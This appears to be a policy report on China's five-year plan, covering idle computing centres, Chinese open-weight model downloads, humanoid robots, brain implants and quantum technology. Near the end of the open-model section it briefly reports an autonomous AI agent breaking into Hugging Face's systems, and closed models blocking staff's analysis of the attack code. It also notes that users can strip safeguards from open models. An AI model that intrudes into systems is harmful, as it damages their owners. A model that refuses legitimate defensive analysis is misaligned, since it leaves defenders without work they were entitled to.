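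Demand for computing capacity depends heavily on the chips. One executive told Securities Times that machines with Nvidia or Huawei chips find customers within a week, while chips from makers ranked fifth to thirtieth in China rarely get any real commercial work. Internet companies buy most of the best Chinese chips, so local governments often have to take what is left. Some poorer regions also bought immature Chinese chips to meet targets for using domestic technology. Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips probably caused some of the waste.

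Better software can sometimes fix the problem. A state-owned company in Shaanxi province installed Huawei's Ascend chips but rarely used them because its staff did not know the software well. After Huawei sent engineers to tune the system, use rose to between 80% and 90%, according to the founder of a computing company in Shenzhen. He did not say how long this took or what it cost.

Location matters as well. Guo compares each region's share of AI computing capacity in June 2026 with market estimates of its share of demand.

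| Region | Share of capacity | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

The surplus in the west is partly deliberate, because the central government wants western data centres to serve eastern customers. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power and a fairly short link to Beijing, has attracted several of the big technology companies. It had 1.2 gigawatts of capacity in operation in 2025, and its operating and planned capacity totalled about 12.5 gigawatts in June 2026. Western sites can succeed, but few places have Ulanqab's advantages.

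Most of the evidence so far points to mismatch more than general overcapacity, but a city that borrowed to buy the wrong chips could still lose money. Zhang Naiqian, who runs a computing company, told Securities Times that chips from lesser brands bought before 2026 might never earn back their cost.

### Chip parks

Local governments also build industrial parks for chip companies, and these parks have a longer history of waste. In Wuhan, developers planned to invest 128 billion yuan in an advanced chip factory. The project ran out of money, and the local government took it over in 2020 before it had produced anything for sale.

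The 113 cities that name chips in their plans cannot all succeed, but capacity to make advanced chips is in short supply. Saige Dadao estimates that SMIC's most advanced lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million. Huawei takes about 43% of this output and the chip designer Cambricon about 11%, leaving more than a dozen other companies to share the rest.

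Duplication is more visible in chip design, which needs much less equipment. China has nearly 20 makers of graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI. Zhang says some of them use orders from local state-owned companies to attract publicity and prepare for a stock-market listing, instead of improving their products. The idle data centres and the weaker chip designers may thus be sustaining each other, since these orders give the designers sales and local governments a showpiece. Ordinary overcapacity is a greater risk in older types of chip, because Chinese factories can still buy most of the machines to make them.

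### Solar panels and electric cars

The same contest between local governments helped create China's solar and electric car industries. Jeremy Wallace writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese companies can make about 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year. That is more than three times what China installed in 2025, a record year. Longi, one of the largest makers, lost more than 8 billion yuan in 2024 as prices fell. Yet China makes over 80% of the world's panels, and they are cheap enough for many poorer countries to install in large numbers.

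Car makers have had a similar experience. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in July 2025 that only 15 of the 129 brands selling electric and plug-in hybrid cars in China would be financially viable by 2030. BYD, one of the strongest, overtook Tesla in 2025 as the world's largest seller of fully electric cars. Local governments wasted a lot of money subsidizing the losers, but the subsidies also gave Chinese companies a huge market in which to compete and improve.

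Ferrario (2026), in *Chine. Des centres de données vides*, argues that data centres repeat the pattern because banks lend according to political priorities instead of expected returns. He expects households and small firms to bear much of the cost. The cause does look similar, but there are three reasons to expect less benefit from the waste:

- **Exports.** A factory can ship unsold panels abroad. An idle server hall in Gansu has few foreign customers, and distance and data rules make it hard to find more.
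- **Learning.** Solar companies cut costs by making more panels. A data centre buys its chips, so most of the learning happens at the chipmaker.
- **Age.** A solar panel works for 25 years or more, but a weak AI chip may be nearly worthless in a few years. The building and its power supply last longer, and a later owner can reuse them.

The most likely equivalent of BYD is therefore a chip company such as Huawei. Public orders gave Huawei revenue and demanding users when its chips were clearly worse than Nvidia's. If it becomes a world leader, Chinese officials may think the result justified some empty server halls. Orders for chips that nobody uses are much harder to defend, because the maker gets paid without learning what is wrong with its product.

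### The plan's controls on building

The plan's main remedy is a call in Chapter 12 for the "orderly" construction of computing facilities. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer interprets this as Beijing reasserting its authority over where companies and local governments build. At a meeting on 30 July 2026, the NDRC used the same phrase to describe one of its tasks for the year.

Most of the firm rules are outside the plan. In early 2025 the NDRC began a national review of data centres, tightened checks on projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from small computing projects, Reuters reported. The NDRC also wanted new projects to show a purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use. According to The Strategist, every data centre should be at least 60% used, and no city should get a new large one while its existing centres are below 50%.

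How strict these rules are depends on which rate officials use. A fully booked centre would only just reach 60% by Zhang Jin's formula, but an operator could report a much higher rate by counting full racks. A purchase agreement is also an imperfect safeguard, because the buyer may be another arm of the state, and the plan encourages government purchases of computing services.

Local projects seem to have become harder to get approved. A provincial official told Securities Times that his government now rejects any project its finances cannot support in the long run, and that counties have stopped copying one another. But Shatian's 100 billion yuan plan, announced the same summer, suggests that local governments are still ambitious. None of the reports on these rules names a project that the NDRC refused or an official who lost his job over an empty centre, so it is hard to judge how much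 effect the rules have had.

The plan also calls for national monitoring of computing power. Beijing could use this to see which centres are idle before it approves more. But at an NDRC press conference in June 2026, spokesman Li Chao said the technology and procedures for monitoring and scheduling still needed breakthroughs. He also said market forces would determine what gets built, with the government coordinating.

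Measures against destructive price competition, which officials call *neijuan* or "involution", mainly target manufacturing. The government's five-year energy plan, published in June 2026, calls for a better balance of supply and demand in the solar industry and less duplication in energy storage and hydrogen equipment. In computing, rules that stop owners of equipment from cutting prices could do harm, because a low price may be the only way to get a small manufacturer to use an old machine. AI Plus is also supposed to make computing cheaper for such firms.

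Beijing is also encouraging the boom it wants to control. The NDRC cites an estimate that the national computing network will bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment during the plan period. Mayors will probably pay more attention to that estimate than to Beijing's calls for restraint.

### Whether AI agents will fill the empty centres

Optimists answer that demand will soon catch up. China's daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, and AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Xie Rendong, an executive at Tencent's financial cloud business, said in November 2026 that demand for computing power was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Tencent sells computing power, so he has an interest in saying this, but the large cloud companies'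 machines are fully used, which supports his claim.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) makes the best case for optimism. It tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centres building by building, and finds high vacancy and strong price competition, but also AI centres that companies build and fill very quickly. It counts about 24 gigawatts of existing data centres, another 20 gigawatts with a planned opening date and about 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced.

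Guo expects shortages to be normal for the next five years. He relies on a forecast that AI computing capacity will grow by about 50% a year to 2030, but capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026. If building continues at anything like that pace, supply could catch up with demand much sooner than he expects.

Agents could help some of the western centres. Guo reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, which is too slow for controlling a vehicle. But if an agent calls a model 200 times while preparing a report, those delays would add up to 20 seconds, which its user might not notice. Running a finished model also takes fewer linked chips than training one, so a centre with 1,000 chips could do useful work. The chips still need working software and enough memory for current models. Securities Times reports that older Chinese chips often have only 64 GB,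 compared with 144 GB in the newest ones. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) also found that advanced computing was in short supply while older machines sat idle, even as token use rose sharply.

Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, proposes measuring the share of space with machines in it, the share of machines allocated to customers, and the share doing productive work. These figures would be most useful if officials published them by chip model and by the year each centre opened. Analysts could combine them with rental prices to distinguish between the possible explanations.

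| Explanation | Centres open for three years | Rental prices |
|---|---|---|
| Owners built ahead of demand | Fill up with the chips they already have | Stay high enough to cover costs |
| Wrong chips or wrong place | Stay empty until owners replace chips or improve connections | Fall for weak chips, stay high for good ones |
| General overcapacity | Stay partly empty even with good chips | Fall below full cost for nearly all chips |

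Price evidence is starting to improve. In November 2026, the market-data company SMM launched an index of rental prices for different chip models. Outsiders would also need to know which local financing companies borrowed to build centres, how much they owe, and whether the centres earn enough to repay the loans.

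## Chinese open-weight models and their lead in downloads

Data centre owners with spare capacity and software firms abroad can download capable Chinese AI models and run them for customers, usually without paying the developer. Chinese models lead in recent downloads, but that lead depends on one company, Alibaba, and mostly on its small models. At the NPC session in March 2026, officials presented China's open-weight models as leading the world.

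### Who made the claim, and with what data

Industry minister Li Lecheng told reporters on 5 March that China had ranked first in downloads of open-source AI models over the past year. He was speaking in the "Ministers' Passage", where ministers take questions during the session. Gasgoo's *Over 300 Humanoid Robot Models Released in China in 2025* gives the period as 2025. Xinhua's report of the claim included no figure or source.

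Two official documents from the same day make vaguer claims. The NDRC wrote that China "now leads the world in terms of open-source AI models". In his work report, the premier credited Chinese models with spearheading the global open-source ecosystem, as Martin Chorzempa notes in the DigiChina forum.

The state newspaper China Daily reported that Chinese models had 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American models. It cited a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing open models.

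That study, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), bases the two percentages only on downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Across all the years in the study, China's share was 6.3% and America's was 27.5%. The data end six months before Li spoke.

Later data support his ranking more strongly. Hugging Face (2026) put China's share of the past year's downloads at 41%, more than any other country's. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main language models. By their count, Chinese models gained about 1.05 billion downloads in the year to March 2026, and American models gained about 550 million.

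| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Longpre and colleagues | All models since June 2020 | 6.3% | 27.5% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads in the year to March 2026 | 41% | Not given |
| Lambert and Brand | Main language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |

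The official figure then jumped to more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models. CGTN reported this number in April 2026, and an industry ministry official repeated it in July, according to China Daily (2026). It is almost nine times Lambert and Brand's total for March. Officials may have included downloads from Chinese sites, modified copies and models that produce images.

Even so, the official figure is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's. In August the company claimed just over 3 billion downloads across all platforms for Qwen, its family of models, according to CCPIT (2026), a Chinese trade-promotion body. If both figures are right and define downloads the same way, other Chinese developers' models must have had about 7 billion downloads between them. But in Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen accounts for 82% of downloads of Chinese models.

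### What a download count measures

Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download. A software company that tests its program 50 times a day and fetches a small model each time would add 18,250 downloads a year. A bank that downloads a model once would add only one, even if it used the model to serve a million customers.

Automated downloads of this kind are common. Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM, a popular program for running models, repeatedly downloaded an old, very small model to test itself. They therefore counted at most one download per user per day and ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

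Such choices greatly change the result. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* shows a table from the same project with China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9%. The table implies about 6 billion total downloads, nearly three times as many as the study analysed, so it probably uses the unfiltered counts.

Small models dominate download counts because they are cheap to run and easy to test with. Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those above 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report. One small model, used mainly for searching text, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, more than all the Chinese language models in Lambert and Brand's data had received by March.

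Alibaba benefits most from this. In February 2026, six of its small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models from six rival developers combined, including OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Without Qwen, China's total in Lambert and Brand's data falls from 1.15 billion to about 208 million, far below the American total of 723 million.

Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with those of similarly sized models at the same age. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B did exceptionally well, while DeepSeek's V3.2 did worse than its peers. But DeepSeek has 47% of downloads among the very largest models, so large Chinese models are popular as well as small ones.

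China's share of downloads depends partly on who gets credit for modified copies of models. Volunteers and companies compress models to fit on a laptop, or train them further for a language or task. The AI Wire reports 28,531 versions of Qwen in one format for ordinary computers, of which Alibaba's team published only 54. China's share is higher if the rest are credited to Alibaba instead of the people who uploaded them.

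Adaptations are probably better evidence of influence than downloads, because adapting a model takes some effort. In February 2026, 70% of the new adaptations that Lambert and Brand tracked started from a Chinese model.

### What people use and pay for

Chinese models overtook American ones in February 2026 in usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to Xinhua's *China's AI ecosystem leads global adoption, powers innovation drive* (2026). In one week of August, Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion of the service's 69 trillion tokens, or about half, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* (2026).

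OpenRouter is a small and unusual sample, though. Its 69 trillion tokens a week come to about 10 trillion a day, while daily use within China alone had passed 140 trillion by March. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because OpenRouter has a limited group of users and favours models that are hard to get elsewhere. Large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in its figures.

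People in poorer countries also use Chinese models. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 11% to 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, according to China Services Info's *China leads global AI development with its open weight models*.

Chinese models earn much less than their popularity might suggest. If they process half of all tokens at a fifth of the American price, they earn only a sixth of the total revenue. A company that runs its own copy may pay the developer nothing. In CAICT's breakdown of the core AI industry, all models and frameworks, open and closed, brought in only about 84 billion yuan in 2025.

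### The plan's few lines on open source

The plan contains little on open source, although officials claim that China leads the world in the field. In EUCLERA's translation, one sentence in Chapter 13 commits the government to strengthening the "open-source ecosystem" and improving how it operates. It covers open-source software in general and does not mention AI models. Box 10, under the heading of international cooperation, adds a promise to speed up the development of global open-source technology and communities.

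The 2025 Opinions are more specific, and Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang have added their own policies, according to China Electronics News (2026). The plan's open-source provisions do not require any company to release its models. Chorzempa points out that Alibaba and others remain free to become more closed.

Officials are also supporting a Chinese alternative to Hugging Face. The industry ministry reported in summer 2026 that a national AI open-source community had more than 11 million users and 70,000 models. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 and now holds nearly 3 million models. A Chinese site would let developers keep sharing their work if an American company or the US government cut off access.

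### Why give a model away

Few large Chinese companies released many models before January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 became famous worldwide. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes how leading companies came to see openness as part of their long-term competitive strategy.

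Alibaba has the clearest commercial reason to release its models for free. It offers Qwen to businesses in South-East Asia and Africa through its cloud service, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The model is free, but customers pay for the computers that run it. A start-up without a cloud business has to earn money from subscriptions or selling access to its model, and free copies compete with both.

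Releasing model weights also helps Chinese companies cope with the shortage of advanced chips. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) argues that openness lets Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier with limited computing power, because wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. More directly, when a German company runs Qwen on its own Nvidia chips, Alibaba gains a user without using any of its own chips.

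For the government, open models make AI Plus cheaper. A hospital or oil company can run one inside its own network and train it on confidential records without sending those records to an outside supplier. Li named lower costs and lower barriers to adoption as the main benefits.

The government also wants influence over technical standards. If developers everywhere build their tools around Qwen, other companies have a reason to make their products compatible with it. Some Chinese models come with support for Chinese chips, which could help Huawei find customers abroad.

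This influence may not last, because users can switch models fairly easily. In January 2025 Meta's Llama handled 37.4% of the tokens that OpenRouter recorded for the ten most popular open models. By August it was no longer in the top ten.

### How close they are to the best closed models

The best Chinese open models have been ahead of the best American ones since late 2024 on both public rankings that Lambert and Brand examined. Chinese laboratories released the largest open model in almost every month from January to August 2026. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones.

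In December, the best Chinese open models were some months behind the best closed models. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) had described Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, as appearing to match the best models in the world, but American companies have since released stronger closed models.

Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites Mozilla research that puts the gap between open and closed models at 3% by some measures. A gap that looks very small on a single test matters a lot when an agent has to complete 50 steps without an error, because a model that gets 94% of answers right makes twice as many mistakes as one that gets 97% right.

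Few organisations can run the strongest open models themselves. The largest Chinese release of 2026 up to August had 2.78 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, these take up about 1,390 GB, so it would take ten of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips just to hold them in memory. A small manufacturer would have to rent access from a cloud company or use a weaker model.

### Pressure to close, restrict or withhold

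Releasing open-weight models suits a company that is trying to catch up, but as its models improve, each release gives away something more valuable. ByteDance already releases only selected components and competes mainly through its own products, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). If Alibaba did the same, China could lose its lead in downloads even if its AI capabilities had not declined.

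Foreign governments' restrictions have mostly targeted Chinese apps rather than downloadable models. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and Australia banned the company's products from government devices a few days later. These measures address the risk of sending data to China. A company that runs the model on its own server need not send any data there, although it may still worry about hidden flaws or political bias.

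Some Western companies want alternatives for these reasons, and Meta and Nvidia both released new open models in summer 2026. American policy has also given foreign customers a reason to prefer open models, because no government can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. Rai mentions a brief ban that summer on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

The same permanence makes misuse harder to control. A developer cannot recall a dangerous model, and skilled users can remove its safeguards. In Commey's mathematical model (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026), keeping an AI model closed helps only to the extent that attackers cannot get something equally good elsewhere. Under its starting assumptions, 39% of sophisticated attackers would still lack a substitute after a year, compared with 50% of defenders, so keeping the AI model closed would hold back defenders more.

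Those percentages are assumptions, and Commey finds that the best policy depends on them. The strongest argument for caution is that few casual attackers could get such a model any other way.

After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safety rules blocked the requests. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines.

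## Humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and quantum computing

Chapter 5 of the plan sorts new industries into two groups. "Emerging industries" have products on sale, and the government wants them to grow faster now. The plan lists eight: next-generation information technology, new energy, new materials, connected electric cars, robotics, biopharmaceuticals, high-end equipment and aerospace. "Future industries" still lack a settled technology or a proven market. The plan lists six: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and nuclear fusion power, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and 6G mobile networks.

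The plan sets different tasks for emerging and future industries, though it defines neither group. For emerging industries, the government will build clusters of companies and open up more places to use their products. For future industries, it will explore "diverse technology roadmaps, typical application scenarios, feasible business models". In other words, it is still unclear which designs will work, what they will be used for and who will pay for them. Officials can also add industries to the list of future industries or drop them from it.

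The plan classes robotics as an emerging industry and embodied AI as a future one. Ordinary industrial robots, mostly arms that repeat a programmed movement, are an established business, and China made about 770,000 of them in 2025. A robot with embodied AI has to work out its movements from what its cameras record, which is much harder. Humanoid robots belong to both groups. Chinese factories can make the bodies by the thousand, but the software that would make them useful is still largely at the research stage.

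### Support for industries without customers

Private venture funds usually have to return their investors' money in about ten years, which may be too soon for a maker of brain implants. The plan calls for ways to increase funding for future industries and share the risk. It also assigns a role to the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, which the NDRC and the finance ministry launched in December 2025. The fund has a 20-year life and invests through regional funds around Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026). Local governments are adding their own money. In February 2026 Beijing announced an 8 billion yuan fund, with 1 billion set aside for brain-computer interfaces and other future industries.

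The government will also set up national research institutes, "concept validation centres" that test whether a laboratory result could become a product, and "pioneer zones" in regions with strong universities and industry. Choosing these regions is sensible, but it gives poorer provinces little chance of taking part.

New products often don't fit existing rules. Under "sandbox" regulation, a company can try a product on a limited number of real customers while officials watch. Under "trigger-based" regulation, officials step in only when a company crosses a set threshold. The plan commits the government only to exploring both approaches, and it gives no funding figures or number of zones or centres.

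### How a humanoid robot learns

A humanoid robot has cameras, motors in its joints, and software that typically works in two layers. Box 3, on new industries, calls these the "large brain" and the "small brain", after the Chinese words for cerebrum and cerebellum. The large brain recognises a cup on a table and decides to pick it up. The small brain turns that decision into movements and keeps the robot upright. Many developers now use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce the movements directly.

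Developers train chatbots on existing text, but there is no comparable store of robot movements, so people have to record them. At a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, workers wear headsets that show the robot's view and use hand controllers to guide it through sorting crates or packing noodles. Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) reports that an experienced trainer gets about one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice one in 300. If each attempt took 20 seconds, the experienced trainer would produce a usable recording about every 17 minutes.

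Box 3 calls for the government to coordinate such training centres, combine real and simulated practice, improve key components and bring humanoids to market faster. Coordination might help centres like the one in Liuzhou. The regional government paid the robot maker UBTech $18 million to equip it, but staff told Reuters that the centre depended on subsidies and had no clear path to profit.

### Shipments and prices

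Chinese companies make far more humanoid robots than anyone else. In 2025, AgiBot of Shanghai shipped more than 5,100 and Unitree of Hangzhou 4,200, while the American companies Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla shipped between 150 and 500 each, according to figures from the consultancy Omdia cited by CGTN. Barclays put the Chinese share of the world market at about 85%, according to Fortune (2026).

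Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two. Three market-research firms, Counterpoint Research (2026), Smart Analytics Global and IDC, counted shipments worldwide. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) report higher totals from two Chinese industry bodies for China alone.

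| Who counted | Coverage | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | About 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | World | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | China | Over 40,000 |

The highest figure, 40,000 humanoids shipped by Chinese makers, is hard to believe. Counterpoint counts 9,700 shipments for AgiBot, a number AgiBot itself quotes, and a little over 7,000 for Unitree. The other Chinese makers would need to have shipped about 23,000, but Counterpoint counts only about 5,000 from all other makers worldwide. The industry bodies may define humanoids more loosely or count orders as shipments.

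Unitree's basic humanoid robot costs about $6,000 in China, a fraction of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges, according to The Star's *Does China have a robot bubble?* (2025). Fortune puts the price of a full-sized model at 180,000 yuan, or about $26,000. That is roughly two years' pay for a Chinese factory worker, so the robot would be a bargain if it could do the worker's job.

### What humanoids do in factories

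So far, robots usually can't do practical tasks fast enough to be useful. *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026) summarises what reporters from the Chinese business publication LatePost found at several demonstrations. At a bearing factory, a robot took 70 seconds to move one bearing from a tray to a bin, a rate of about 51 an hour. The reporters thought that even a tenfold increase in speed would not be enough. Another robot spent 15 minutes trying to fold a towel and did not finish.

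These demonstrations may not represent the best machines, but sales figures also suggest that few humanoids do industrial work. By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, data collection and research. Another 19% were for service jobs such as guiding visitors. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 4,000 robots in total, and some of these were probably still on trial. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). "Commercial" could include robots that companies rent out to dance at events, which would explain much of the difference.

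Unitree's accounts support the lower estimate. Ding reports that less than 10% of its 2025 revenue came from industrial uses, and half of that was for company tours. More than 70% came from research.

Factory use is growing from this small base. AgiBot has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment forecast for its industrial Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000, and has opened a plant that can make 10,000 humanoids a year, according to TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory that can build an android*. In November, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026), it introduced a model whose battery lasts eight hours, long enough for a normal shift. Chinese manufacturers are good at the kind of improvements now being made to batteries and motors,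 but it is less clear how soon the software will improve.

Smart Analytics Global expects annual shipments of humanoid robots worldwide to reach half a million by 2030, GDN Online reports. Even if that forecast is right, the number of robots will not show whether AI Plus is working. Arcesati suggests looking at output per worker in each industry instead.

### Too many similar makers

In November 2025 NDRC spokesperson Li Chao warned of a possible bubble in humanoids. More than 150 companies were making very similar robots, which could flood the market and squeeze out real research, according to Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). Li warned again in August 2026, this time against a "herd-like rush", according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). China still had more than 140 makers in September,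 so the shake-out that many investors expect has evidently not happened yet.

Financial regulators have gone further than the NDRC. Unitree's shares rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in Shanghai in August, but by late September they had fallen 55% from their peak. Regulators then informally held back stock-market listings by other humanoid makers, according to *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

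Their main worry was where the robot makers' revenue came from. A local government may put up 80% to 90% of the initial money for a centre that collects training data, and the centre then buys robots. In the arrangements Ding describes, a state-owned company can be a robot maker's shareholder, business partner and customer at once. One maker's prospectus showed that four of its five largest customers were local governments or state-linked companies. One training-data centre bought 80 million yuan worth of robots and later resold some to schools. A source close to investors told Reuters that some makers' valuations could fall by 60% to 70% without this revenue.

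This looks very much like what happened with the empty computing centres, and the NDRC's response may add to the problem. In August Li promised a national system for collecting high-quality data from real robots, because a lack of data is holding back training. The system would be useful if centres recorded tasks that factories need and shared the results, but if each city just builds another centre, the system will mostly generate more state orders.

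The industry has some real customers. Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.82 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its buyers include American universities and AI laboratories. Selling good, cheap robots to researchers is a sound business, though a much smaller one than replacing factory workers.

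### Brain-computer interfaces

When people try to close a hand, nerve cells in the part of the brain that controls movement produce a recognisable pattern of electrical activity, even if a spinal injury stops the signal from reaching the hand. A brain-computer interface picks up this pattern through electrodes, and software translates it into a command, for example to a motorised glove that closes the hand.

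The main design choice in a brain-computer interface is where to put the electrodes. Electrodes closer to the nerve cells pick up more detail but carry a greater risk of damage. A cap on the scalp needs no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal. NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle, has eight electrodes that rest on the membrane around the brain. NeuroXess, also in Shanghai, is developing a flexible implant that goes under the membrane. Neuralink, Elon Musk's American company, threads 1,024 electrodes into the brain.

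China's medical regulator approved NEO on 13 March 2026, the day after the vote on the plan. On 13 July surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted it in a patient who had lost much of the use of a hand in a car accident ten years earlier. Liu describes NEO as the world's first implantable brain-computer interface that doctors can prescribe commercially. The American regulator cleared an electrode film from Precision Neuroscience in April 2025, but only for use in the body for up to 30 days.

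China got a commercial brain implant, NEO, to patients before Neuralink by choosing a simpler and safer design. Space Daily's *China approved the world's first commercial brain implant before Neuralink* (2026) presents NEO's approval as a race that China won, but a paralysed patient might reasonably prefer either device. NEO helps people grasp objects, while volunteers in Neuralink's trials, who numbered 21 by January 2026, can move a cursor and play computer games by thought.

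Other Chinese devices are following. NeuroXess's implant entered a fast-track review in July, according to *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026). People's Daily Online reported that the regulator approved an implant in October that sends sound signals directly to the brainstem for people whose hearing nerves do not work. American patients have had access to a similar device since 2000.

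Officials have also been writing the rules that brain-computer interface companies need. In June 2026 China's medical device regulator issued principles for classifying the devices. According to *China releases world's first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical device standard* (Du and Li, 2026), in September it approved a standard for devices that use AI to process brain signals, which takes effect a year later.

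Box 3 calls for new electrodes, specialised chips, better decoding software and databases of Chinese speech. The gap between eight electrodes and 1,024 helps explain the first two. The databases are necessary because software that turns brain signals into English words would not work for Mandarin, in which tone changes a word's meaning. The box lists three uses, all medical: diagnosing and treating brain disease, helping patients recover movement, and monitoring health. Box 8, on frontier research, goes further and includes building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

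Investment in Chinese brain-computer interface companies is growing quickly from a low base. Liu reports that 43 companies raised 9.37 billion yuan between 2013 and May 2026, with more raised in the first four months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Neuralink raised $650 million in one round in June 2025, nearly half the Chinese total. Chinese companies still have to show that their implants last for years and persuade hospitals and insurers to pay for them.

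### Quantum communication

Quantum technology appears in Box 8 but not in Box 3, which suggests planners see it as further from the market than humanoids or brain implants. The goals in Box 8 are a quantum communication network that joins satellites with cables on the ground, two kinds of quantum computer, and better quantum measuring instruments.

Quantum communication is mainly a way for two parties to agree on a secret key. The sender transmits single particles of light, and an eavesdropper who measures them disturbs them in a way the parties can detect. The parties discard any key that someone may have intercepted and use a secure one to encrypt their message with ordinary methods.

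China is well ahead in quantum communication. It launched Micius, the first satellite for the purpose, in 2016 and opened a fibre line of about 2,000 kilometres between Beijing and Shanghai the next year. In 2025 Chinese and South African scientists reported using a much smaller satellite to share encryption keys between the two countries, 12,900 kilometres apart.

The value of China's lead in quantum communication is disputed. Fibre absorbs light, so the line from Beijing to Shanghai has about 30 relay stations, and someone who broke into one could read the encryption key. The American and British security agencies advise their governments to rely instead on new encryption methods that run on ordinary computers and should resist attack by quantum ones. These methods are much cheaper to install, although they rely on mathematical problems that someone might one day solve. China therefore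 leads partly because other countries have chosen to spend their money elsewhere.

### Error correction and fault-tolerant quantum computers

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both, and a group of qubits can be in a combination of a vast number of states. Measuring the group gives only one of those states, so programmers have to make the wrong answers cancel out. They know how to do this for certain problems, such as simulating molecules or breaking some widely used forms of encryption.

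Qubits make errors far too often for long calculations. Engineers can spread the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and keep checking them for faults. If the physical qubits are good enough, each increase in their number makes the logical qubit more reliable; otherwise, this method adds more errors than it removes. A fault-tolerant computer uses this method to run long calculations correctly even though its parts keep failing.

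Google reported passing this threshold in December 2024 with its 105-qubit Willow chip. Each step up in size cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. A team at the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, reported the same kind of result a year later with its 107-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.2, but the factor was only 1.4.

That difference greatly affects how many physical qubits each logical qubit needs. Google's largest logical qubit had an error about once in 700 rounds of checking. To reduce this to once in a million, Google would need ten more steps and about 1,460 physical qubits per logical qubit. If the Hefei team started from the same error rate and each step reduced it by a factor of 1.4, it would need 22 steps and about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. A useful machine may need hundreds or thousands of logical qubits, so the Chinese team has more to gain from better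 qubits than from a bigger chip.

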